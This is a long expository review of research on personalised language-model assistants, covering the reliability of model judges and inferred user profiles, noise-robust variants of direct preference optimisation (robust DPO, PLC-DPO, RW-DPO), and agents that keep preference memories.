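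Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer. Similarly, a judge that treats creativity as relevant to a question about scales will mark another model's choice of that trait as correct.

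### Rewarding answers that look personal

In the third stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only traits that most of the annotators had considered relevant, so a poor choice of traits should not have been the main problem. Each of the five models wrote personalised answers, which the annotators compared with generic ones on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

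The annotators rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. It slightly improved the answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

Model judges rated the same answers higher than people did, with averages from 3.41 for Gemma to 4.02 for Llama. A developer could correct for consistently high ratings by subtracting a constant, but the larger problem is that the judges' ratings often differed from people's on which answers had benefited. The correlation between each judge's ratings and the human average ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Llama had the highest correlation in the paper's table, although the text describes the open models' correlations as very low.

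Several of the open models used as judges gave higher ratings to answers that named one of the user's traits. Such an answer can begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continue exactly as it would have for anyone else. Naming a trait changed the human annotators' ratings by only 0.03 points on average, while Claude rated such answers 0.39 points lower.

The models that named traits most often in their own answers also rewarded naming them most as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90). The two rankings of the five models differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. This suggests that a model may be especially bad at noticing its own habits, but five models aren't enough to establish it.

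These comparisons don't show whether naming the trait caused the higher ratings, because the answers also differed in other ways. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested the effect of a personal manner more directly. They gave 100 requests to Qwen3.5 27B, once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The model received no information about the user either time. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

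The pretence raised the average personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89, while the overall quality score fell from 8.06 to 6.46. The judge had no profile to compare the answers with, so it could only assess whether they sounded personal. When the judge received a randomly chosen list of user attributes, the pretence raised the personalisation score much less, from 4.87 to 5.48. A judge therefore needs information about the user to assess personalisation, and even then tone alone still raises its scores somewhat.

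A judge can also detect that an answer handles personal information badly but misidentify the problem. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic conversations, each with one suitable answer and one deliberately flawed one. For example, a user might first ask for online-only options and later prefer a mix of online and in-person ones. A flawed answer might ignore the new preference or still follow the old one.

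When an answer failed to use relevant information, two human annotators recognised the problem 94.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best model reported. On the full test, the models classed 26.6% of these answers as making the opposite mistake, using information that should not apply. A developer who trusted that diagnosis would make the assistant use even less of the information it had. Highlighting the relevant messages helped only slightly, so the models' main difficulty was judging how the information should affect the answer rather than finding it.

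People were much less reliable at recognising over-personalisation, detecting only 56.3% of cases. Kimi K2.5, the model that did best on the other error, detected 70%, but it also flagged 26% of the suitable answers, compared with 5.5% for people. Training a model to recognise over-personalisation is difficult when people disagree so much about when an answer is too personal.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained reward models on the annotators' ratings. The models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with the human ratings, no better than the strongest existing judges. The annotators' ratings had an average correlation of just 0.325 with one another, so if the annotators were equally reliable, a fourth like them would be expected to correlate at only about 0.44 with the average of the other three. More training data might close the gap between 0.3 and 0.44, but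 it wouldn't show what the user would have preferred.

### Strangers' judgements about strangers

All of the human labels in Zhang and colleagues' study came from third parties rather than the users themselves. The person who asked for a French translation may really have been learning French, and nobody could ask them. An annotator may also have accepted a plausible trait that the user would have found absurd. The error rates therefore measure how often models disagree with careful readers, and they could be higher or lower if the users judged the traits themselves.

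The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas ranging from 0.310 on the finished answers to 0.426 on relevance. Even the relevance figure probably overstates how much people in general would agree, because Zhang and colleagues tried out seven annotators, dropped two whose answers were unusual, and chose three whose agreement with one another fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

The annotation page for relevance also showed the models' votes. If the votes influenced the annotators, they probably made people and models look more alike than they are, because people tend to move towards an opinion they have just seen.

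Taking a majority vote or an average hides the remaining disagreement. A checker trained on such labels can learn that one translation request is weak evidence of a hobby, which most readers would accept, but not that one user enjoys hearing their interests mentioned while another finds it intrusive, because averaging removes that difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the user should ultimately judge the quality of a personalised answer. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that four model judges predicted users' self-reported satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

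## Checking a research assistant's inferences with the researchers themselves

An annotator can reject an implausible trait, but only the user can say whether a plausible one is true. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, therefore had 21 researchers judge what a system had inferred about them. The system, MyScholarQA, is a deep research tool, which means that it searches for academic papers and writes a report with citations. It personalises the report in three steps:

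1. The user picks some papers, and a language model infers a profile from them. The profile covers what the user knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what they believe. Each statement cites passages from the papers, and the user can edit it or switch it off.
2. The user asks a question, and the system proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics or skipping basic definitions. Some actions draw on the profile and others only on the question. The user decides which to keep.
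3. The system writes the report and highlights the passages that carry out each action.

### Good results without any users

Balepur and colleagues first tested MyScholarQA on synthetic users. Each synthetic user was a set of real computer science papers with the same first author, paired with a research question from an existing benchmark. The papers' authors took no part in this test.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, rated 97.1% of the system's profile statements as accurate. Given a profile and two lists of actions, it chose the personalised list over the generic one 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had generated the lists. The system's reports scored higher than those of five other systems on three of five measures.

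The judge's preference for personalised actions is weak evidence, because the system wrote them from the same profile that the judge used to assess them. In a preliminary study, five real users liked personalised and generic actions about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. That study was tiny and used an earlier version of the system, and all five users preferred the personalised reports. Still, the judge probably favoured the personalised actions almost every time because they resembled the profile.

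The accuracy score has a similar weakness, because a statement counted as accurate if it didn't contradict the papers it cited. If a researcher has run one user study and otherwise proves theorems, the statement "Your papers test systems with real users" could count as accurate by citing that study. A member of the team checked samples of the judge's accuracy ratings by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but this shows only that the judge applied the definition correctly.

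### What the researchers objected to

For the main study, the team hired 21 computer science researchers who already used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute session. They spent about half the time reviewing their profile, then chose actions and rated the reports, thinking aloud throughout. They were satisfied in 73% of their 1,044 judgements.

One member of the team sorted the objections into 20 kinds, and a second member checked 60 of the judgements and agreed with 90% of them. The table shows the nine most common kinds, as shares of the faults in each type of output.

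| Output | Objection | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the researcher's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies to the whole person what fits only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | States a convention of the field | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that misrepresents the researcher | 12.2% |
| Action | Is too narrow and would leave out useful information | 43.8% |
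| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the chosen action | 22.8% |

If a researcher studies how well speech recognition copes with background noise, a profile that calls this work "adversarial robustness" uses the wrong term, because that usually means resistance to deliberate attacks. If only one of the five papers tests children's speech, "You specialise in children's speech" is an overgeneralisation. "You enumerate contributions", an example from the study, is true but useless, since most computer science papers list their contributions. "You prefer small, controlled recordings to large datasets" would be a false contrast if the researcher has built a large dataset.

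The model's instructions may have caused some of these faults. They required it to explain how the researcher differed from most others in the field whenever this wasn't obvious, which could lead it to draw false contrasts if the papers offered no such comparison. The instructions also prohibited mentioning conventions such as listing contributions, but conventions still made up about an eighth of the profile faults.

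The choice of papers is another possible cause. Participants could bring papers they had written, admired or needed for a current project. A statement about writing style could therefore describe a paper's author rather than the user.

People also rejected statements that were true, so the 73% isn't an accuracy rate. In 8.3% of the profile faults, the statement fitted the papers but described something the researcher didn't care about. Of the faults in actions, 13.5% arose because the user doubted that the system could carry out the action. One participant skipped complex actions until the system seemed to have understood the basics. A system that learned from such a rejection would record a dislike that the person didn't have.

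Balepur and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that their offline measures missed all nine common faults. One measure checked whether reports followed the chosen actions, which overlaps with the last fault in the table. Another found that 16% to 28% of personalised actions conflicted with the question, compared with 6% to 11% of generic ones. This was an early sign that personalisation could lead the system off topic. But no offline measure could have shown which true statements a researcher considered unimportant.

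### Predicting the researchers' ratings

The team then tested whether four language models could predict the ratings when told which fault to look for. For each output a researcher disliked, the test included two that the same researcher liked, one chosen at random and the other chosen as the most similar in style to the disliked output. The models received the material the researcher had seen, a definition of the fault and six examples, and had to predict whether the researcher was satisfied.

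Since two-thirds of the outputs were liked, always answering "liked" would be right about 67% of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than this baseline on any of the nine faults. Giving them fewer examples or removing the definition of the fault didn't help.

However, the test could easily fail to detect modest skill in a judge. Judging from the published shares, there were only about 54 to 129 cases for each fault. To beat 67% on a standard significance test, a judge would need to be right nearly 80% of the time on the smallest set and about 74% on the largest. The team used an even stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

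A judge can also be less accurate than the baseline and still be informative. Suppose researchers disliked 30 outputs and liked 60. A judge that flags 18 of the disliked outputs and 21 of the liked ones is right in 57 of 90 cases (63%), while always answering "liked" would be right in 60. Yet researchers disliked 46% of the outputs the judge flagged, compared with 33% of all outputs, and the judge's kappa is 0.23. A developer could use such a judge to decide which outputs to check first.

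Other features of the test may have lowered the scores. The instructions defined a satisfied user as one who would find no fault, "no matter how minor", which may have led the judges to predict dissatisfaction too often. The task was deliberately hard, since it included liked outputs that closely resembled disliked ones. The researchers didn't repeat their ratings, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach is unknown.

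The study covered one system and one academic field, and its judges had no training on users' ratings. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on enough ratings might do better. Their results are a good reason not to replace the researchers with an untrained judge, but they don't show that the ratings are unpredictable.

### Other people who checked their own profiles

Two other studies asked people to judge statements about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that used 18 people's ChatGPT histories to infer things they had not stated. The participants rated 215 of these inferences. They considered 77.2% accurate and were neutral about another 7.0%.

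Some of the errors matched those outside annotators had found in other people's conversations. The tool treated a pasted job description as a fact about the user and a single request as a habit. It also inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a business course.

Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (13.9%) of little use to the system. The overall accuracy may not apply to typical inferences, because each participant picked six that stood out and the tool added six that it rated as especially sensitive.

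In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), 18 people checked statements that Llama 3.3 70B had inferred from their last 200 emails. On average, they marked 76% as correct. But statements are more likely to be correct when they are safe guesses. One of the correct statements was that the person knew investments could lose money, which is true of most adults.

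The system also gave each statement a confidence score. Shaikh and colleagues describe these scores as well calibrated, with most of the error due to underconfidence. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not). The system scored 0.17, where lower is better. Giving every statement the same 76% confidence would score about 0.18, so the system's confidence scores probably did little to separate true statements from false ones.

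The three studies' overall figures of 73%, 77% and 76% are close, but the first measures satisfaction with profiles, actions and reports together, while the other two measure whether people thought statements about themselves were correct.

### Why other judges look more reliable

Some studies report that model judges are far more reliable, but they usually compare the judge with outsiders who have the same description of the user. Suppose a user is wrongly described as preferring short answers. A model and two annotators who read that description all choose a three-sentence explanation of mortgages, but the user wants the full one. Their agreement shows that the model can apply the description, but not that the description is true.

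In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) found that a judge agreed with a majority of graduate students 90% of the time (kappa 0.80). They took the profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky and the questions from a separate collection, URS Bench. The people in the profiles had not asked the questions, so nobody could say which answer they preferred.

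One of their training examples combines a question about naming an orange cat with the profile of a doctor who likes football and Brussels sprouts. The answer suggests "Maradona" and "Brussel". Anyone who reads the profile can see these names are personalised, but the doctor may not want a cat, or may not want to name one after a vegetable.

Li and colleagues also checked the profiles against the original posts and found support for 88.2% of 1,288 claims. A supported claim can still be false. For example, their instructions for extracting traits include an example in which "I took 5,252 photos last night" becomes "Photography Lover", but the person who posted it could have been photographing a wedding for work.

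*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that carry out tasks on a phone, reports even higher figures. The user is a fictional person, Jordan Avery, with 3,051 recorded activities. The judge receives Jordan's profile as the truth and a checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent booked Jordan's usual restaurant. Across 100 attempts, each checked by one person, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the checklist items (kappa 0.89).

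The design removes much of the uncertainty that a real preference judge would face. Reviewers changed Jordan's records where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, until the records clearly supported one. The agents saw these records but not the profile. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, made the right choice for 76.3% of the preferences it could have inferred. Some of its failures may have been mistakes in operating the phone, but inferring a preference was clearly harder than checking a choice against a profile. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between applying a user's criteria and inferring them.

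Agreement falls when outsiders have to guess what someone else would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, or called them about the same. They agreed with two model judges in 59.0% of ratings on average, and with one another in only 47.4%. Agreement with the models rose to 83.2% after the researchers excluded ties and cases in which the two models disagreed, so how good a judge looks depends on which cases are counted.

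In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers from the point of view of an assigned persona. They agreed with model judges 89.5% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 50.0% on prompts with requirements specific to that persona. The sample was small, and the personalised answers were often long and technical.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
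| *iPrefBench* | Did the agent meet each item on the checklist? | Annotators checking the same items | 95.7% agreement, kappa 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | Which answer better suits this profile? | Students with the same profile | 90.1% agreement, kappa 0.80 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which conversation would the user prefer? | Outsiders reading both conversations | 59.0% agreement, kappa 0.34 |
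| *From Feelings to Metrics*, personalised prompts | Which answer would this persona prefer? | Outsiders imagining the persona | 50.0% agreement, kappa −0.06 |
| Balepur and colleagues | Was this researcher satisfied? | The researcher | No significant gain over the 67% baseline |

Tests with the users themselves are rare. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major venue for language research. Only two tested their systems with real end users. One, also led by Balepur, had eight users, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 users of a tool that recommends academic papers. Of the 31 papers, 17 or 18 used language models as judges (the review gives both figures), and ten of these checked whether the judge was reliable. The review covered only papers with "personalization" or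 "personalized" in the title, and one person classified them, so it may have missed relevant work.

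## Training on preference labels when some are wrong

Few researchers compare a judge's labels with the users' own preferences, so a developer who trains on those labels usually doesn't know how many are wrong. The damage depends on that number, and even more on whether the mistakes have a pattern.

The Bradley–Terry model turns preference labels into scores using the formula σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. If someone would choose a full explanation of mortgages over a short one 90% of the time, the full one must score ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points higher.

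Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs no separate reward model. It calculates the score from the assistant itself:

R(*a*) = β · log(probability of *a* now / probability of *a* before training).

An answer therefore scores well if training has made the assistant more likely to write it. (The full formula has another term, but it is the same for both answers and cancels.) The constant β controls how far the assistant can move from its original behaviour. For each labelled pair, training tries to reduce the loss

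L(winner, loser) = −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

Each step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The step is weighted by σ(R(loser) − R(winner)), so labels that contradict the current scores have the most influence. Suppose the assistant already scores the full explanation two points higher, as it should. A correct label then has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong one 0.88, about seven times as much.

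### What random errors do to a preference

The simplest assumption about wrong labels is that each one has the same probability ε of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair and whatever happened to the other labels. If a person prefers *a* with probability *p*, a label can favour *a* in two ways. Either the person prefers *a* and the label is right, or the person prefers *b* and the label is wrong. The probability that the label favours *a* is therefore

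*p̃* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *p̃* − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(*p* − ½), so random errors pull every preference towards 50% by the same proportion. With ε = 0.24, roughly the error rate of the best model on Personalized RewardBench, a 90% preference looks like a 70.8% one, and the gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.9.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that ordinary DPO trains the model towards this smaller gap, so more data won't restore the original one. The better answer still scores higher if fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the assistant learns to favour it less. With β = 1, correct labels would multiply the odds of the full explanation over the short one by nine, while the labels with errors multiply them by only 2.4.

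### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss so that random errors cancel on average. Their robust DPO uses

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(winner, loser) − ε · L(loser, winner)] / (1 − 2ε),

where "winner" and "loser" are the answers as labelled, rightly or wrongly. The first term is the ordinary loss, weighted by the probability that the label is right. The second subtracts the loss for the opposite label, weighted by the probability that the label is wrong, to cancel what the wrong labels contribute. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the strength of the preference. With ε = 0.24, the two losses have weights of 1.46 and −0.46.

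To see why this works, let L₊ be the loss with the true label and L₋ the loss with the opposite label. A correct label contributes [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] / (1 − 2ε), and a wrong one contributes [(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊] / (1 − 2ε). Averaging these in proportions 1 − ε and ε cancels the L₋ terms and leaves L₊ with a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average is therefore exactly the loss that correct labels would have given.

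Robust DPO adds the same amount, ε / (1 − 2ε), to the weight of every label, without identifying which ones are wrong. A wrong label therefore pushes the assistant harder in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary DPO. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 labelled pairs, after flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO, matching the score from training on correct labels. The conditions were favourable because the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores and flipped the labels at random.

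### Why one user's labels run out first

Even a perfect correction for wrong labels can't recover the information they lose. Random errors at rate ε shrink the difference between a real preference and an even split to 1 − 2ε of its size, but the labels still vary by chance about as much as before. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. The number needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which matches the factor Chowdhury and colleagues derive for robust DPO.

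| Share of labels that are wrong | Comparisons needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 24% | 3.7 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

The factor is approximate, and is more accurate for weak preferences than for strong ones. If someone chooses the full explanation 90% of the time, correct labels vary little, so errors add proportionally more variation. With ε = 0.24, estimating that preference takes about 8.5 times as many labels as it would if every label were correct.

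After a reduction by a factor of 3.7, a company with ten million comparisons from all its users still has the equivalent of 2.7 million correct ones, which is plenty. A user with 50 labels has the equivalent of about 14. To match 50 correct labels, that user would need to give 185, which would take about six months at one a day, and by then they may want something different.

### Nine signals with one mistake

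These calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose an assistant has nine signals about whether a user likes short answers, each right 70% of the time, and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the nine signals are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the judge always misreads 20% of users, perhaps because they write tersely when they are busy, and its errors about everyone else are independent. If 70% of all signals are correct, the judge must be right 87.5% of the time about those other users. Taking the majority of nine signals per user then gives the right answer for nearly all of them but for none of the terse users. Overall accuracy is therefore just under 80%, and more signals cannot raise it above 80%.

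### Methods that doubt, remove or reweight labels

Label smoothing is the simplest way to keep training from relying too heavily on any one label. It sets the target probability that the labelled winner is better to 1 − ε instead of 1. This assumes that every label is equally doubtful. The loss becomes (1 − ε) · L(winner, loser) + ε · L(loser, winner), which adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Smoothing stops the assistant from becoming extremely confident on the basis of a few labels, but it also pulls preferences towards 50%, as the wrong labels have already done. With ε = 0.24, the preference that fell from 90% to 70.8% falls again to 60.8%.

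Filtering is a form of data cleaning, which *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines as removing incorrectly labelled pairs or correcting their labels. Filtering depends on recognising wrong labels, which is often impossible from one label alone. Even if we know that someone prefers *a* 70% of the time, a label for *b* could be an error, or the person could have wanted *b* on that occasion. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that if each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, even the best possible test for flipped labels would be wrong 30% of the time in this example.

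Reweighting keeps every pair but gives doubtful ones less influence. Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, leaves a label at full weight unless it conflicts more than mildly with the assistant's current scores. Beyond that, the stronger the conflict, the less weight the label gets, and in extreme cases the method can reverse the label. PLC-DPO, by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), also starts from the current scores, but divides each label's influence among the possibilities that it is right, that it is reversed, and that neither answer is clearly better. Both methods assume that the assistant has already learned mostly correct preferences. If it hasn't, they may give too little weight to labels that would have corrected its mistakes.

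*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reweights individual tokens instead of whole answers, since an answer with one factual error may otherwise be fine. Its theory gives the least weight to tokens that would change the model most and come from pairs with a high risk of being mislabelled. But nobody knows the risk for each pair, so in practice the method uses the probability the model assigns to each token.

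### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can test these methods by flipping a known share of the labels in a dataset. Cho and colleagues flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a collection of preference comparisons, and used the result to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with each method. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 80 questions with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The table shows how often each method's answers won. ROPO combines a modified loss with filtering, and Dr. DPO guards against unreliable pairs.

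| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |

PLC-DPO did best at every flip rate, but each figure comes from a single training run. When Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO three times on unflipped labels, its results on the same questions had a standard deviation of seven points. Chance could therefore explain why PLC-DPO and ROPO both appear to improve when the flip rate rises from 10% to 20%, as well as PLC-DPO's five-point lead at 30%.

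Tests on two other datasets, with a larger model, support PLC-DPO more strongly. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when both trained on the original labels. When 30% of the labels were flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons on one dataset and 69.5% on the other.

Luo and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback test with three training runs per setting and 2,000 questions. They gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. As before, the figures are win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

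| Method | None flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the lost performance. Label smoothing did worse than no correction, as one might expect, since it weakens preferences further. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost little performance from the flipped labels, and both beat ordinary DPO even without them. Either UltraFeedback already contained many wrong labels or the two methods also help for some other reason.

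The second explanation is plausible because neither method was good at finding the flipped labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across all labels, so when 20% of labels were flipped, they received 20% of the correction. RW-DPO targeted flipped labels better, but it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Cho and colleagues had found better detection with a larger model, where PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher probability of being reversed than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

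How many wrong labels a model can tolerate also depends on how easily it can distinguish the two sides of a preference. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to tell statements that express an attitude from statements that don't. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, and averaged ten runs. One attitude was a willingness to make deals with agents one can't communicate with, and the other was a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations of the two sides were much further apart for the first attitude (a distance of 18.3, compared with 5.1 for the second).

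Accuracy on the first attitude stayed high until a larger share of labels was flipped, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost in a straight line. Both fell to chance when 50% of labels were flipped, because the labels then contain no information. Im and Li's theory predicts this pattern. If the two sides are far apart and there is enough data, random errors do little harm until they affect nearly half the labels. If the sides are close together, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped labels.

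Personal tastes may often be harder to learn when some labels are wrong. A correct answer about mortgages is easy to tell from a nonsensical one, but two good explanations that differ only in how many examples they use are probably much harder to tell apart.

### How a preference judge breaks the assumptions

All the training experiments above flipped labels at random, but a preference judge's errors are rarely random. Qu and colleagues allow for two error rates, ε₀ when the person prefers *a* and ε₁ when the person prefers *b*:

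*p̃* = (1 − ε₀)*p* + ε₁(1 − *p*).

GPT-5.2's bias towards memory-based answers was strong enough to reverse the majority preference. The figures in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that it was wrong about 22% of the time when people preferred the memory-based answer, and about 58% of the time when they preferred the other one. As a result, it chose the memory-based answer in 67% of comparisons, although people preferred it in only 45%. Random errors at the same overall rate of 42% would have given 49%, leaving the other answer still ahead.

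Robust DPO would make this worse. Its correction amounts to estimating the true preference as (*p̃* − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which here gives an impossible 159%. Training would push the assistant even harder towards memory-based answers that most people didn't want. A developer who knew both error rates could recover the true 45%, but would need roughly 26 times as many labels as with an error-free judge.

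Luo and colleagues tested systematic errors in a simulation. Each simulated preference was a set of weights on features of an answer, and the methods had to recover the features' relative importance. The researchers flipped labels at random in one version and tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other, much as a judge might go wrong whenever an answer contains bullet points. They varied the flip rate from 10% to 40% and repeated each setting 100 times.

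Ordinary DPO learned weights that pointed about 22 degrees away from the correct direction with random flips and 34 degrees away with systematic ones. The best correction reduced the 34 degrees only to 32, whereas correct labels would have reduced it to 9. Im and Li expect their results to hold for the average error rate when rates differ between pairs. That seems safe only if the differences are unrelated to the answers' content.

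Some methods look for signs of unreliable labels, such as divided votes, that systematic errors don't produce. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in preference labels, in part because model judges make errors. Their method uses the share of votes for each answer, obtained for instance by asking a judge several times, and discourages the assistant from becoming confident when the votes are divided. But if a judge gives the same wrong verdict every time, the votes are unanimous and the method doesn't protect against the error. A judge whose grading instructions favour agreement with the user could easily do this.

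Qu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. In theory, it can learn weights that cancel the effect of wrong labels, given some reliable labels for comparison. Reliable labels are hard to get, so the method instead learns weights that keep the model's preferences stable when a request is translated into Chinese and back. A model that has learned to favour long answers may well still favour them after the translation.

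The error rate is also unknown. Suppose it is 24% and someone prefers the full explanation 90% of the time, so the labels record that preference 70.8% of the time. A developer who assumes a 10% error rate will correct the 70.8% only to 76%, and one who assumes 30% will get an impossible 102%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing different values on held-out data, but a systematic error will be in the held-out labels too.

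First-person labels would help, but measuring an error rate precisely takes many of them. If a judge is wrong on 24 of 100 comparisons that users have labelled themselves, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Training would then need between about two and eight times as much data as it would with error-free labels. The error rate for each type of request or each user would be even less certain, which matters because judges do much worse for some people than for others.

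### When an unusual taste looks like an error

Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer full explanations, 20 prefer short ones, and every label is correct. The combined labels favour full explanations 80% of the time, as they would if all 100 users preferred full explanations and 20% of the labels were wrong. A developer who assumed that 20% were wrong and applied robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would estimate that users prefer full explanations (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 100% of the time. The correction would erase the preferences of the 20 users who want short explanations, even though their labels were correct.

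Several researchers warn against treating disagreement as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that annotators may disagree because a question is ambiguous, they interpret it differently or they have different values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that differences between people are part of what a model should learn. By contrast, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, treats wrong labels as one kind of minority preference. It tries to identify which labels match the general public's taste, so that the rest have less influence.

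A method can favour the majority without being designed to. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with an independent reward model, whose scores contradicted 22.9% of 8,000 labels that nobody had flipped. PLC-DPO tended to treat the same labels as suspect, which they report as evidence that it detects wrong labels. But the scores of a reward model trained on many people's preferences will also contradict correct labels from someone with unusual tastes. In another test, PLC-DPO was more likely to treat a pair as having no clear winner if human annotators had disagreed about it. Cho and colleagues consider this a success, and it is sensible if each annotator was unsure. If the annotators were sure but wanted different things, the method weakens the effect of their real preferences on training.

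A developer can often separate the two cases by recording which user each label came from. Suppose every user has ten labels and 20% of all labels are random errors. A user who prefers full explanations would then have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of getting eight or more labels in favour of short ones. If 20 of the 100 users have such a record, they almost certainly differ from the rest in some way. But they may not prefer short explanations, because a judge that labels every hurried reply as a preference for brevity would produce the same record for 20 busy people. To find out, the developer would have to let those users choose between a short and a full answer themselves.

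## Keeping a record of preferences over many interactions

The harm that wrong entries in a user profile do depends on how long they last as well as on how often they arise.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an agent from Meta that builds a profile from scratch and revises it as it goes. It keeps short notes about each user and handles each request in three steps:

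1. **Ask before acting.** The agent searches its notes for anything relevant. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user a question and saves the answer.
2. **Act from memory.** The agent chooses an action using the request, the notes and any answer it has just received.
3. **Update after correction.** If the user objects, a language model decides whether the objection contains personal information and summarises it as a note. The system merges this with the most similar existing note, or adds it separately if none is similar enough.

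In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate what to bring and learns that Kate likes Coke. The next day Kate is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke again. Kate explains that tea is better at such times, so the agent has overgeneralised. On the third day it brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the agent lacks information about what the user wants, but it can detect the gap and ask. In the second, the agent is confidently wrong and doesn't ask, because its notes give a clear answer that is out of date or doesn't fit the situation.

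### Why the agent needs both questions and corrections

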